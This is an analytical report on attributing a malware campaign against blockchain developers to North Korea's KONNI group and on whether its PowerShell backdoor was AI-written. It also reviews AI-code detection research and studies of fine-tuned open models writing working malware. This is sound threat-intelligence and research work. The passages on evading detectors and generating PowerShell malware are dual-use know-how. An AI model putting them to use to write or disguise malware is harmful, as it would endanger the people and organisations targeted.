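Suppose, for illustration, that an unrelated group had a one in ten chance of producing each of the four similarities by accident. If the similarities were independent, the group would produce all four one time in 10,000. But a group that had obtained and adapted KONNI's old files might well produce all four at once, so four similarities are hardly better evidence against that explanation than one.

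North Korean groups share tools. According to *Kimsuky APT43 analysis of the new PebbleDash AppleSeed toolset*, the malware PebbleDash began with the Lazarus group, and Kimsuky has used it since at least 2021. In 2023, analysts at Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, described shared tools and targets among the country's groups and thought that the pandemic had marked a significant shift in how they operated. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) warns that many attackers, not only North Korean ones, now rent or share malware, which makes it harder to tell who is behind an intrusion.

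An outsider could also have copied KONNI. Security companies publish descriptions of the group's methods, and researchers can get many of its files from VirusTotal. Criminals who wanted a working infection chain could have taken one from there without caring whose it was.

Deliberate imitation is also possible. ThreatCluster, a site that summarises security news, describes a case from early 2026 in which MuddyWater, a group working for Iran's intelligence ministry, disguised an espionage operation as an attack by the Chaos ransomware gang.

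Someone else could have imitated KONNI, but nothing in the files points to it. KONNI would be an odd choice for anyone planning to steal cryptocurrency and blame North Korea, because TraderTraitor is far better known for such thefts. An imitator would also want investigators to notice the false clues, and two script names from an old attack are easy to miss.

Sharing between North Korean groups is the more serious alternative, and the blockchain theme gives it some support because other North Korean groups specialise in that field. The evidence for North Korean involvement is therefore stronger than the evidence for KONNI in particular. KONNI is still the most likely culprit, because the similarities are to its files and no published evidence points to another group.

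Check Point Research did not connect any of the campaign's internet addresses to an earlier KONNI operation. A match might have helped identify who was responsible, but it might have identified only the country. Clifford and colleagues found that fake IT workers and hacking teams often share the same VPN exit nodes, the servers through which their disguised traffic reaches the open internet. One address that the IT workers used had also appeared in the Bybit theft.

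### Whether anyone has confirmed the attribution

No other company appears to have published its own analysis attributing these files to KONNI or to have disputed Check Point's attribution. Much of the news coverage provides little independent support because it repeats Check Point's argument. For example, Cybersecurity Help's *North Korean Konni hackers deploy AI-Generated PowerShell malware against blockchain devs* lists the same similarities and credits them to Check Point.

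The nearest thing to confirmation is ESET's (2026) report on October 2025 to March 2026, a period that covers both versions of the malware. ESET wrote that several North Korean groups were pursuing developers and the cryptocurrency business. Lazarus and DeceptiveDevelopment spent a long time building relationships with valuable targets, while Kimsuky and KONNI preferred "quicker, more opportunistic attacks". A ZIP archive with a ready-made project document fits that description fairly well. ESET's account makes it more believable that KONNI was interested in such targets, but it does not identify the files Check Point analysed.

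Later discoveries that seem to confirm an attribution may partly depend on it. Once one firm has labelled a set of files as KONNI's, analysts elsewhere compare new malware with those files, so a mistake in the first label can spread to later ones. A later operation that resembles the blockchain campaign is good evidence that the same people or tools were involved, but weaker evidence that those people were KONNI.

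The KONNI case involved no known theft, so investigators could not trace stolen funds as they could in the Binance case. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) attributes that theft to TraderTraitor based on how the money moved in the first hours afterward. Rival firms can follow the same transfers because blockchains are public. The FBI, which can also draw on evidence that companies never see, named the same group within days. North Korea denied responsibility.

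### KONNI, Kimsuky and APT37

Even if KONNI carried out the campaign, it is not clear which part of the North Korean state was responsible. Press reports often link KONNI to two other groups, Kimsuky and APT37, and some treat KONNI and Kimsuky as the same group.

In their September 2026 map, Clifford and colleagues place Kimsuky under the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, formerly the Reconnaissance General Bureau. They place Reaper, which is another name for APT37 according to MITRE, under a different agency, the National Intelligence Agency. This is the secret police, which was called the Ministry of State Security until June 2026. Mandiant's analysts had assigned Kimsuky and APT37 to the same two agencies in their account of how North Korean hacking was organised before the pandemic.

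The two agencies compete for Kim Jong Un's favour, so it would be strange for a group to belong fully to both. However, Cybersecurity Help's *North Korea-linked hackers abuse Android security feature in new cyber campaign* reports that, according to Genians, KONNI shares targets and infrastructure with both Kimsuky and APT37. This could mean that the groups cooperate, that they use the same suppliers, or that people have moved between them. Clifford and colleagues describe a recent example of such movement. North Korea dismantled another body, the United Front Department, in 2024, and analysts believe that some of its hackers went to each of the two agencies.

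On balance, KONNI looks closer to Kimsuky. Clifford and colleagues write that some experts regard Kimsuky as a "mega-cluster" with several branches. They list TA406, a cluster tracked by Proofpoint that overlaps with KONNI, as one of those branches. But the overlap may cover only some of TA406's attacks, and those may not be the ones that resemble Kimsuky's.

The kind of evidence a company collects affects where it draws these boundaries. Proofpoint filters email, so it can group attacks by senders and messages. A company that mostly studies malware is more likely to group them by code. ESET tracks Konni and Kimsuky separately. MITRE warns in its entry on APT37 that some researchers report all North Korean state hacking under the name Lazarus. Clifford and colleagues instead split Lazarus into six groups.

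Journalists have to summarise these links briefly, and their descriptions differ. The Record wrote that researchers had "previously linked" Konni to Kimsuky, which is accurate but vague, and shortened this to "Kimsuky-linked hackers" in the headline. Another article from The Record mentions APT37, TA406 and Konni as if they were three separate groups, although other publications give TA406 as another name for Konni. ThreatCluster's *North Korea's Konni APT Targets Android and Windows Users in September 2025* describes Konni as "also known as Kimsuky". It was summarising the attacks on Android phones, about which Genians had claimed only shared targets and infrastructure.

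A company would defend itself against the January files in much the same way whichever attribution is correct. The attribution matters more to governments deciding whom to sanction and to anyone judging whether KONNI really changed its targets. If KONNI is a branch of Kimsuky, an attack on the cryptocurrency business is less of a change.

### What AI-written code does to attribution

Analysts have long used programming style as a clue to authorship. Programmers differ in how they name things, how they handle errors and which mistakes they repeat, and some leave comments in their first language. If a large language model writes the code, much of the style comes from the model. Two unrelated groups using the same model could then produce similar scripts, and one group could appear to be two after it changed models. Check Point Research suggested that KONNI might be using AI partly to "standardize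 code", but it did not discuss what that would mean for attribution.

North Korean operators had begun to hide some of these clues without AI. Clifford and colleagues found that the fake IT workers switched their internal messages from formal Korean to English around October 2022, apparently on orders. The switch made the workers less distinctive online.

AI authorship does little to weaken the attribution to KONNI, because none of the four similarities depends on the style of the January backdoor. They are in the shortcut, a file name and the small scripts around the backdoor, and Check Point Research reported no sign of AI in any of these.

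Check Point Research connected the AI-written backdoor to KONNI because it arrived in a package with KONNI-like parts, and pointed to nothing in the backdoor's own style that was typical of the group. Whoever assembled the package had the backdoor, but may have received it from a colleague or another unit. The evidence that KONNI used an AI-written backdoor is therefore stronger than the evidence that KONNI's own members prompted a model to write it.

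Attribution would become harder if the group also used a model to rewrite its shortcuts and batch files. Old script names might survive, since a model editing a file often keeps the existing names. If they didn't, analysts would have to rely more on servers, targets and the movement of stolen money. The published analysis of the January campaign includes little about servers and nothing about money movements.

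## The signs in the code that an AI wrote it

Check Point Research had no record of anyone asking a model to write the backdoor. It argued from the text of the decoded script, where it found three signs of AI:

- a clear opening description, in English, of what the script does
- a tidy division into sections, each handling one task
- a placeholder comment, a note telling the script's user which value to replace with their own, in this case "your permanent project UUID"

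The mutex's name included the project's UUID, a long identifier, usually random, that two projects are very unlikely to share.

The researchers conceded that clean structure and comments "alone are not sufficient" to show that an AI wrote code, and called the placeholder comment "far more telling". The Hacker News (2026) listed the three signs side by side, so its readers could not see how much the argument depended on the placeholder comment. Check Point's version for customers left out both the signs and the concession.

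### Why tidy code is weak evidence

Malware authors have good reason to leave out comments, because comments help investigators. Check Point Research therefore thought the opening description unusual for PowerShell malware from either ordinary criminals or state-backed groups. Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at the security company HUMAN Security, made a similar point in a November 2026 interview, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026). She notices comments that describe every function in the same format, sometimes with emojis. Commenting this way is good practice in ordinary software, she said, but "not something a malware author would do".

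Kaye added that not every script with these features comes from a model. In her current job, as far as she knew, she had not analysed any malware written entirely by AI, so her list comes from scripts that only looked AI-written.

Studies of ordinary software suggest that models comment more than people, but the difference is one of degree. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found a higher ratio of comments in AI-generated files than in human-written ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) found that both people and models commented frequently in solutions to programming exercises. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that hard-to-read human code often lacks comments, while hard-to-read model code often has redundant ones.

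Most of the people who wrote the code in these studies had nothing to hide, so the gap may be wider in malware. But Check Point Research did not count how many malicious scripts open with a description. PowerShell has a standard format for such descriptions, which its help system can display, so a programmer who learned the language at work might write one out of habit.

The division into sections is even weaker evidence, because most programmers learn to organise code this way. The researchers treated a script with one task per section as untypical of malware authors and so as a sign of AI, but when attributing the malware to KONNI, they described a chain of small scripts with one narrow task each as typical of the group. A group that likes to divide its work into small jobs might well organise a longer script the same way. Both claims could still be true, since splitting work between files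 differs from organising a single file.

### What the placeholder comment shows

The word "your" is the most informative part of the placeholder comment. People who comment their own code usually write for themselves or for colleagues who will maintain it. The writer of this comment was addressing someone who would use the finished script, as a chatbot does when it answers a request for code.

To get from the comment to an AI-generated backdoor, a reader has to accept five statements:

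1. The comment was in the script that the attackers used.
2. Its writer was addressing another person.
3. Models often write comments like this, and people who write malware seldom do.
4. No other explanation for the comment is nearly as likely.
5. The model that wrote the comment also wrote most of the script.

Check Point Research published an image of the comment and the hashes of the malware's files, so there is little reason to doubt that the comment was there. Its wording makes it fairly clear that the writer was addressing another person.

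The researchers gave less support for their claim that the phrasing is "highly characteristic of LLM-generated code", with no figures for how often it appears. They also wrote that such comments are common in "AI-produced scripts and tutorials". If they meant tutorials in general, and not only those written by AI, then by their own account a person could have picked up the phrasing from a tutorial.

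Placeholders do occur in conversations with chatbots. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code from real chatbot conversations, had to filter out strings such as "insert_your_key" before it could look for genuine secrets. But models learned to write placeholders from human-written text. To judge the comment, a reader would also need to know how often it appears in malware written without a model's help.

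Even if a model wrote the comment, it may not have written the rest of the script. Someone could have asked a model for a few lines that set an identifier and prevent a second copy from running, then pasted them into a program written by hand. In that case, the backdoor would be AI-assisted rather than AI-generated.

Check Point Research moved between calling the backdoor "AI-assisted" and calling it AI-generated, even within its discussion of the signs, which ends with the stronger claim that the backdoor "was generated using an AI system". The published signs better support "AI-assisted", which requires only that a model wrote some of the text.

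### Other explanations for the comment

A person could have copied the code from a tutorial, since tutorial writers also address strangers who will need to put in their own values. Kaye told Zorz that example code from the internet still turns up in malware, where analysts can recognise it by placeholder names such as "MyWindowClass". She takes such a name as a sign that the malware's author did not write that code. But neither such a name nor the comment in KONNI's script shows whether the author copied the code by hand or got it from a model.

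The code's other details make a tutorial a less likely source, because the tutorial would have to cover a permanent project identifier, a check for a second running copy and a report on the computer every 13 minutes. Tutorials tend to use round numbers, and 13 looks more like one person's choice. Researchers could test the tutorial explanation by searching for the comment in code published before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but Check Point Research did not report such a search.

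A careful programmer could also have written the backdoor for a colleague. In some hacking groups, some people write the malware and others use it, and an operator would need to know which value to set. English would be an odd choice for two Korean speakers, although North Korea's fake IT workers had switched to English for their internal messages by then.

The rest of the package counts slightly against this explanation. Whoever prepared the first batch file left in a command to start a missing program. The backdoor is well documented while the batch file was carelessly edited, which suggests that they came from different sources, although neither source has to be an AI model.

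The attackers may have adapted a legitimate script. Companies use scripts to keep track of their computers, and it would be normal for such a script to have a description, tidy sections and a note about which value to change. The part of the KONNI script's opening description that Check Point Research quoted would suit such a tool. It mentions nothing malicious and describes a "project" that runs one copy at a time and sends system information. Somebody could later have added the checks for analysts' tools, the attempt to gain administrator rights and the ability to run the attackers' commands.

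This explanation is hard to dismiss because it accounts for all three signs. It also allows for some AI involvement, since a model may have written the legitimate script.

Planted comments are the least likely explanation. Malware authors sometimes write comments for whoever analyses their code, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes one meant to derail AI-assisted analysis. But KONNI had little obvious reason to make its malware look AI-written. If the group wanted to hide its programmers' habits, it did so poorly, because the October version contained script names that researchers already associated with KONNI. The attackers also obfuscated the backdoor, so anyone who didn't decode it would have missed the comments.

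### How the description compares with what the script did

The opening description matches the behaviour Check Point Research reported in two respects. The script allows only one copy of itself to run, and it sends information about the computer, though the details of how it does so don't quite match.

The 13-minute interval for sending this information seems inconsistent with the randomised intervals at which the backdoor checked for commands. The description also mentions a GET request, which a browser normally uses to fetch a page, but in the picture the researchers published, the request to the command server is a POST, which a browser normally uses to submit a form.

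These differences may exist because the backdoor used one timer for sending information and another for collecting commands, and made both types of request. The researchers did not comment on the differences, so readers without the files can't tell whether this explanation is right.

If the description was wrong, somebody probably changed the script after its first version. Varying the timing is a natural improvement to a simple program that already works. A person could have made the change by hand and forgotten to update the description, as programmers often do. A model asked to change one function could also have left the opening lines unchanged.

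A mismatch would suggest that the script had more than one version. This would slightly weaken the claim that the backdoor was AI-generated, because a person may have written the later additions.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

How much the placeholder comment should change a reader's mind depends on how often it appears in AI-generated scripts, how often it appears in other scripts, and what proportion of malicious PowerShell scripts are AI-generated (the base rate). Check Point Research gave none of these numbers, so the ones below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

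Suppose that 20% of 10,000 malicious PowerShell scripts are AI-generated, and that a comment like KONNI's appears in 1 in 20 of the AI-generated scripts and 1 in 500 of the others. The comment would then appear in 100 of the 2,000 AI-generated scripts and 16 of the other 8,000, so about 86% of the scripts with the comment would be AI-generated.

The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions, keeping the comment in 1 in 20 AI-generated scripts throughout.

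| Assumed base rate | Assumed rate of the comment in other scripts | AI-generated scripts with the comment | Other scripts with the comment | Probability that a script with the comment is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 500 | 100 | 16 | 86% |
| 5% | 1 in 500 | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 20% | 1 in 100 | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 250 | 10 | 96% |

A base rate of 20% means the odds that a script is AI-generated are 1 to 4. If the comment is 25 times as common in AI-generated scripts as in others, finding it multiplies the odds by 25, giving 25 to 4. If it is only five times as common, the odds rise to 5 to 4, slightly better than even.

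The right base rate for late 2025, when the attackers were preparing these files, is unclear. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) recommends treating AI involvement in malware as a "default working assumption", even without visible signs. Taking this to mean a base rate of 50% would give a probability of 96% in the KONNI case, but it assumes that AI was as likely as not before the file is examined. "Involvement" also covers much more than scripts that a model mostly wrote.

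The analysts presumably read the script and picked out the line that looked most like a model's work, rather than deciding in advance to look for a note about a permanent project UUID. A fair comparison would therefore count every human-written script with any line that an analyst would have found equally suspicious. The rate of such scripts could more realistically be 1 in 100 than 1 in 500.

Some leftovers are much more common in AI-generated code than in human-written code. In a test on ordinary code, *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) used the amount of ordinary text mixed into a program to flag 10.3% of AI-generated samples and only about 0.1% of human-written ones. These laboratory results may not carry over to malware.

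The script's opening description and tidy sections should slightly raise the probability that an AI wrote it. But they aren't independent of the placeholder comment, because a person who writes notes for users is also likely to describe the script and organise it well. Counting each sign separately would overstate the evidence.

The absence of the comment would be only weak evidence against AI authorship. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, a script without it would still have a 19% chance of being AI-generated, down from 20% before checking for it. Rules that search large collections for signs like this one would therefore miss most AI-generated scripts.

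### Slopoly and other code judged by its style

In March 2026, IBM cited similar evidence about Slopoly, a PowerShell backdoor that its researchers had found on a server during a ransomware attack. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* calls the backdoor "likely" AI-generated because it had extensive comments, detailed logging, thorough error handling and accurately named variables. The code also contained an unused function, which the researchers thought could be left over from repeated requests to a model.

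Slopoly's comments describe it as "polymorphic", meaning that it can change its own code while running, but it can't. The researchers took this as another strong sign that an AI wrote it, because they think AI-generated software tends to include exaggerated descriptions of how advanced it is. But a human developer who wanted to impress customers might exaggerate in the same way.

The quoted description of KONNI's backdoor leaves out most of its functions, whereas Slopoly's comments overstate what that program can do. KONNI's mismatch looks less like a model's exaggeration than an old description of a program that somebody later extended.

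IBM X-Force knew more about the attack it investigated than Check Point Research did about KONNI's. It had recovered the script from a victim's server and knew the attackers had used it to keep their access for more than a week. But its evidence about authorship was no better, and it could not determine which model had written the script. It suggested a less advanced model because the code was mediocre.

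Huntress, another security company, was much more confident that AI had written a PowerShell script an intruder used to map a company's network in June 2026. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". The intruder had left a placeholder server name unchanged, and the script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED". Huntress inferred that the intruder had kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code worked. The script also tried five ways of finding the same server, where a person would typically choose one or two.

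The unchanged server name is good evidence that the intruder did not write that line. But people who share scripts on forums also leave placeholders in them and describe the scripts as fully fixed. AI is the most likely explanation for the signs taken together, although "undeniably" is too strong.

An invented detail can be better evidence of AI authorship than a tidy style. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had written a program to exploit a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the code included teaching-style explanations and an invented CVSS score, a standard rating of how serious a flaw is. Criminals have little reason to make up a rating in their own code, and they could hardly have copied it from a tutorial, because the flaw was still secret.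 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped. Check Point Research described nothing comparable in KONNI's backdoor.

### VoidLink and the records its developer exposed

Two days before its KONNI report, Check Point Research published much stronger evidence in another case. Its *VoidLink* (2026) describes a large, sophisticated set of malware for Linux, the operating system on most cloud servers. The developer had left a server folder open to the internet, exposing source code, plans and files from TRAE, an AI coding tool made by the Chinese company ByteDance. TRAE had automatically saved parts of the developer's instructions to the model.

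The plans described three teams of programmers working for some 30 weeks. But the earliest plan was dated 27 November 2025, and according to a test report, the malware already worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code by 4 December. Someone had also uploaded a compiled version to VirusTotal by then, which supports the timing independently of the developer's own files.

The source code closely followed the coding rules in the plans. When the researchers gave the plans to the same coding tool, its model began to produce code that resembled VoidLink's in structure and content. They concluded that AI had written almost all of VoidLink, probably under one person's direction.

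Check Point Research did not have the full conversation with the model, and it named the coding tool but not the model behind it. The experiment showed that a model could have written VoidLink from the plans. Without the recovered instructions and dates, the case that a model did write it would not have been convincing.

Analysts who judged VoidLink by its code alone were less successful. The researchers at first thought a well-resourced team had produced it. Sysdig's *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026), published four days before the account of the records, did better and put the probability of AI assistance at 70–80%. Its evidence included debugging messages with identical formatting, uniform version labels and the placeholder name "John Doe".

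Sysdig was right that the developer used AI, but it seems to have underestimated how much. It thought a skilled developer had supplied the design and used AI for routine parts. Judging by the records, the model also seems to have turned the developer's general guidelines into a detailed design. Sysdig treated precise technical comments in Chinese as evidence of a human author, but the recovered plans were also in Chinese and appeared to come from a model.

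In its March digest, Check Point Research wrote that AI's part in VoidLink had been "invisible" until the developer's mistake revealed it. That is an exaggeration, given Sysdig's earlier estimate. The code's style provided a useful hint that AI was involved, but it gave a poor idea of how much the model had done.

Signs are also easier to find once an analyst knows that an AI wrote the code. In *VoidLink*, Downing found structured "Phase" labels, wordy debugging messages and traces of documentation in the finished program. These survived compilation because, unlike ordinary comments, they were part of the text that the program used.

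Elastic's *Illuminating VoidLink* has since added to the evidence. It describes a separate collection of files with the development history of the part that hides the malware. The developer had built several generations of this part and tested it on real targets. A history like this can show what existed at each stage, which is very difficult to work out from a finished program.

### What stronger evidence about KONNI would look like

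Development records would be the best evidence in the KONNI case too. The attackers might have left drafts of the backdoor on a server, along with files from a coding tool or a saved chatbot conversation. Investigators would still have to connect these to the campaign's files, for example through the project identifier. If a draft contained that identifier and was saved with the request that produced it, there would be little doubt that an AI wrote the backdoor.

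An AI company might also have evidence that its models were used to write malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude models to modify and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Anthropic could name the malware and describe what the models contributed because it had observed the operators using Claude.

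ReversingLabs, which analyses malware, had independently received files from the same operation. It counted five builds of one component in 25 days, a pace that fitted Anthropic's account, but said its data "cannot show whether AI produced it". Check Point Research had similarly limited evidence, because it had the malware but no record of how it was made.

The researchers did not identify a model, and none of the three signs points to a particular one. An AI company could search its records for the project identifier or the unusual comment. It would find nothing if the attackers had run a model on their own computers, used another company's service or changed the text afterwards, so an unsuccessful search would not show that a person wrote the backdoor.

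Researchers already have the October 2025 backdoor and could compare it with the later script to see which parts of the script were new. If the backdoor had the same functions but none of the three signs, a model may have rewritten an existing program. If it had the same comment, KONNI was probably using that code months before the January report. Neither result would prove AI authorship.

Researchers could also look for similar comments in malicious PowerShell scripts from before late 2022. Hardly any of those scripts could have come from a chatbot, so the search would roughly show how often people write such comments in malware. KONNI's comment would be much weaker evidence of AI authorship if 1 in 100 old scripts had a similar one than if 1 in 500 did. The researchers would need a large collection, because even a rate of 1 in 500 would yield only about 20 examples in 10,000 scripts.

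## Controlled experiments on AI-written code and malware

Check Point Research judged a single script by three signs its analysts associated with AI. In an experiment, researchers know who or what wrote each sample, so they can count how often such judgements are right. Other researchers have tested whether models can write working PowerShell malware.

### Telling one model's code from another's

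Some of the highest accuracy figures come from an easier problem than the one in the KONNI case. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, could tell which model had written a piece of code. They had 20 models complete each of 250 web development tasks ten times, which produced 50,000 programs. They then made four altered versions of each program, bringing the total to 250,000 samples.

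Their best classifier was an adapted version of CodeT5, a language model for code. Given five closely related OpenAI models, it identified the correct one 95.8% of the time. The paper's summary reports 94.6% accuracy with ten models and 88.5% with 20, but the detailed results are slightly lower, at 93.6% and 86.0%. Random guessing among 20 models would be right 5% of the time.

The classifier remained fairly accurate on altered code. After the researchers replaced variable names with short meaningless ones, it was right 90% of the time with five models and 84% with 20. Removing comments and spacing gave almost the same results. On programs that the researchers had obfuscated and then partly restored, its accuracy was 90% with five models and 80% with 20. Programs left obfuscated were harder to classify, partly because obfuscation made them much longer.

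Tihanyi and colleagues think the classifier relied mainly on how the programs were organised. They compared code from three of the models by how values passed from one variable to another. Programs by the same model had an average similarity of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for programs by different models.

This suggests that a model's coding patterns could survive the kind of obfuscation KONNI used. But the experiment included no human-written programs. The classifier had to attribute every program to one of 20 models, so it would have attributed a human-written script to one of them too.

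### Telling AI-written code from human-written code

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the distinction that matters for KONNI, between "AI-involved" files and other files. A file counted as AI-involved if a model had written or substantially changed any part of it, so the category includes both AI-assisted and AI-generated code.

They made two versions of a small language model, one trained on AI-written files and the other on human-written ones. Each version gives a probability for every token, a word or fragment of code, based on the text before it. The researchers scored each token as follows:

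score = log(probability from the AI version) − log(probability from the human version)

A positive score means the token is more typical of the AI-written files. The detector averages a file's scores and flags the file if the average is above a threshold. For their main test, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written files.

| What the model did | AI-involved files detected |
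|---|---|
| Wrote a whole file from a description | 79% |
| Did the same, but was new to the detector | 80% |
| Wrote its own version of a human's file | 74% |
| Made scattered edits to a human's file | 31% |
| Completed a file that a human had begun | 12% |
| Filled gaps inside a human's file | 6% |

The detector worked as well on code from unfamiliar models as on code from familiar ones, so an investigator may not need to know which model KONNI might have used. It did much worse when a person had written part of the file. A second version, which also examined the file in blocks of eight lines, detected 26% of the files that a model had completed and 11% of those in which a model had filled gaps. If a model contributed only a few lines to KONNI's backdoor, a detector of this kind would probably miss them.

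False alarms were rare on whole files. Xu and colleagues ran four versions of the detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when few programmers used AI, and each version flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of them. The rate varied by programming language, reaching 4.31% for one version on Dart, a language used mostly for phone apps. Each version flagged at most one of the 382 shell scripts, which do similar work to PowerShell scripts but on other operating systems. The researchers gave no figure for PowerShell.

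Judging single lines was far less reliable. When the researchers ran a detector on individual lines, it marked 17% of those in the same pre-2022 files as AI-written. An analyst reading a placeholder comment can draw on knowledge this detector lacks, such as what malware authors usually write. Still, most human-written files of any length would contain several lines marked as AI-written, and Check Point's argument depends heavily on one line.

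### How much depends on the comments

Xu and colleagues' detector depended heavily on comments. Averaged over the six kinds of file, it detected 47.1% of AI-involved files, but only 21.4% when the researchers left comments out of the calculation. Using only the comments, it detected 22.9%.

*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* seems to contradict this. Its detection method still averaged 93 to 94 out of 100 on short Python exercises with the comments removed, while older statistical methods scored between 39 and 71.

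The two results use different measures. A score like the one in the Python study shows how often a detector ranks an AI-written sample above a human-written one, with 50 as chance. Xu and colleagues also calculated this kind of score, and it fell only from 84 to 80 without comments. Their detector still ranked most files roughly correctly, but it could no longer identify many AI-involved files without also flagging more than 1% of the human ones. An investigator who wants to avoid false accusations needs a detector that can find AI-involved files while flagging very few human ones. The Python exercises were also a simpler test than whole files from real projects.

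Comments can also mislead a detector. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a research competition, describes two typical mistakes by its detector. It classified a very short human-written function as AI, partly because the function had no comments, and a heavily commented GPT-4 function as human, because it resembled a tutorial. Check Point Research treated explanatory comments as a sign of AI, while this detector had learned almost the reverse from its training samples. Whether comments point to AI depends on which people and models an investigator compares.

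### Unfamiliar languages and settings

In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) measured how well detectors perform on code unlike their training samples. The collection has two million samples in nine programming languages, not including PowerShell, with code from 77 models. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software.

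They measured performance with the macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the fraction of samples assigned to a category that belong there with the fraction of that category's samples that the detector finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the human and AI categories, so a detector can't score well by always giving the more common answer.

The detectors averaged 0.63 on familiar languages and familiar kinds of software. The average fell to 0.42 with new languages, 0.20 with new kinds of software, and 0.21 with both. Random guessing would have scored 0.46 on the test as a whole, so detectors trained on puzzles scored below that on unfamiliar code. A detector trained on ordinary software could fail on malware for the same reason, since malware authors write for different purposes and often hide their work.

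All the detectors mislabelled some of the same human-written samples as AI, but they never all mislabelled the same AI-written sample as human. Orel and colleagues examined the mislabelled human code and found no consistent AI-like features, only that it differed from the human code in the training set. They also found that explanatory words often led detectors to label unfamiliar code as AI. KONNI's backdoor is unusual for malware and contains explanatory text, so it might well trigger the same error.

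In a separate test, detectors had to distinguish human, AI-written and hybrid code, as well as code designed to pass as human. The hybrid samples were human code that a model had rewritten or completed, and the best detector classed 58% of them as fully AI-written. Check Point Research made the same kind of error in shifting from "AI-assisted" to "AI-generated" if a person wrote much of the backdoor.

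Orel and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, to label a sample of the human and AI-written code. It scored between 0.57 and 0.62, better than the trained detectors but still too unreliable to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a script.

Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried their detectors on the collection from *Droid* (2025), another study of AI-written code. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, their best version detected 14.5% of the AI-involved samples. After they trained it on part of that collection, it detected 94.0%. They concluded that detectors learn more about how a particular collection was made than about AI-written code in general.

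Attackers can make detection even harder by asking a model to imitate a human programmer. In *Droid*, detectors mistook AI-written samples made to look human for human-written code more often than for other kinds of AI-written code. The explanatory comments in KONNI's backdoor suggest that nobody tried to disguise its code this way.

### Why a high score says little about one script

Researchers often test detectors on roughly equal numbers of human-written and AI-written samples, but an investigator's collection may have far fewer AI-written ones. As with the placeholder comment, a flag is less reliable when a smaller share of the samples is AI-written.

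The table shows this for 2,000 scripts. The first two rows use rates close to Xu and colleagues' results for whole AI-written files. The last two are based on the assumption that the detector does worse on an unfamiliar language. The numbers of AI-written scripts are also assumed.

| AI-written scripts among 2,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
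|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 800 | 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 80% | 1% | 80 | 19 | 81% |
| 100 | 15% | 1% | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| 100 | 15% | 4% | 15 | 76 | 16% |

Overall accuracy would hide the problem. In the last row, the detector labels 1,839 of the 2,000 scripts correctly (92%), because most are human-written and it does not flag most of those. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* includes a real example from a task with more than two categories, in which a detector had an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro F1 of only 8.6 out of 100 because it favoured the most common category.

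A detector that averages over a file is also less reliable on a short script, because it has less evidence and a few unusual lines can change the result. Orel and colleagues excluded samples of fewer than six lines from their collection, so their results don't cover the shortest scripts.

None of these studies measured detection and false-alarm rates on decoded PowerShell malware about as long as KONNI's, which would be the useful figures for this case. The 95.8% in the JavaScript study measures accuracy in choosing between five models, so it can't replace those rates.

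### Whether models can write working PowerShell malware

In June 2026, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues tested this in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*. They collected 1,944 malicious samples, made up of 1,127 one-line commands and 817 complete scripts of up to about 250 lines. They removed the obfuscation and paired each sample with a plain-English description of what it did.

The researchers used four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Each had between 7 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models. In early trials, the models did not write PowerShell malware accurately enough, so the researchers trained them further on part of the collection. They then asked the models for scripts matching 236 descriptions they had held back.

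Most of the results were valid PowerShell. In 6.6% of cases, the best model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made errors that would stop Windows from reading the script. For the other models, the figure was between 13% and 21%.

The researchers compared behaviour by running each generated sample and its real counterpart on identical isolated Windows computers. They applied 198 public rules, each of which detects a suspicious action or sequence of actions. They excluded any case in which the real malware triggered no rule, which left 212 cases.

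They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. If T is the set of rules that the real malware triggers and G is the set that the generated version triggers, the index is the number of rules in both sets divided by the number in either:

J = |G ∩ T| / |G ∪ T|

If the real script triggers rules A, B, C and D, and the generated one triggers B, C, D and E, they share three of the five rules triggered, so the overlap is 3/5, or 60%. Missing A and adding E both lower the generated script's score. It would score 100% only if it triggered exactly the same rules as the real one.

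For the DeepSeek model, the median overlap was 84.5%, and 48.4% of cases overlapped completely. The other three models had complete overlap in 46.6%, 41.3% and 30.8% of cases. The researchers also tested compressed versions, which can run on less powerful computers. The DeepSeek model's rate of complete overlap fell to 35.9%, and the highest rate among the compressed models was 40.2%.

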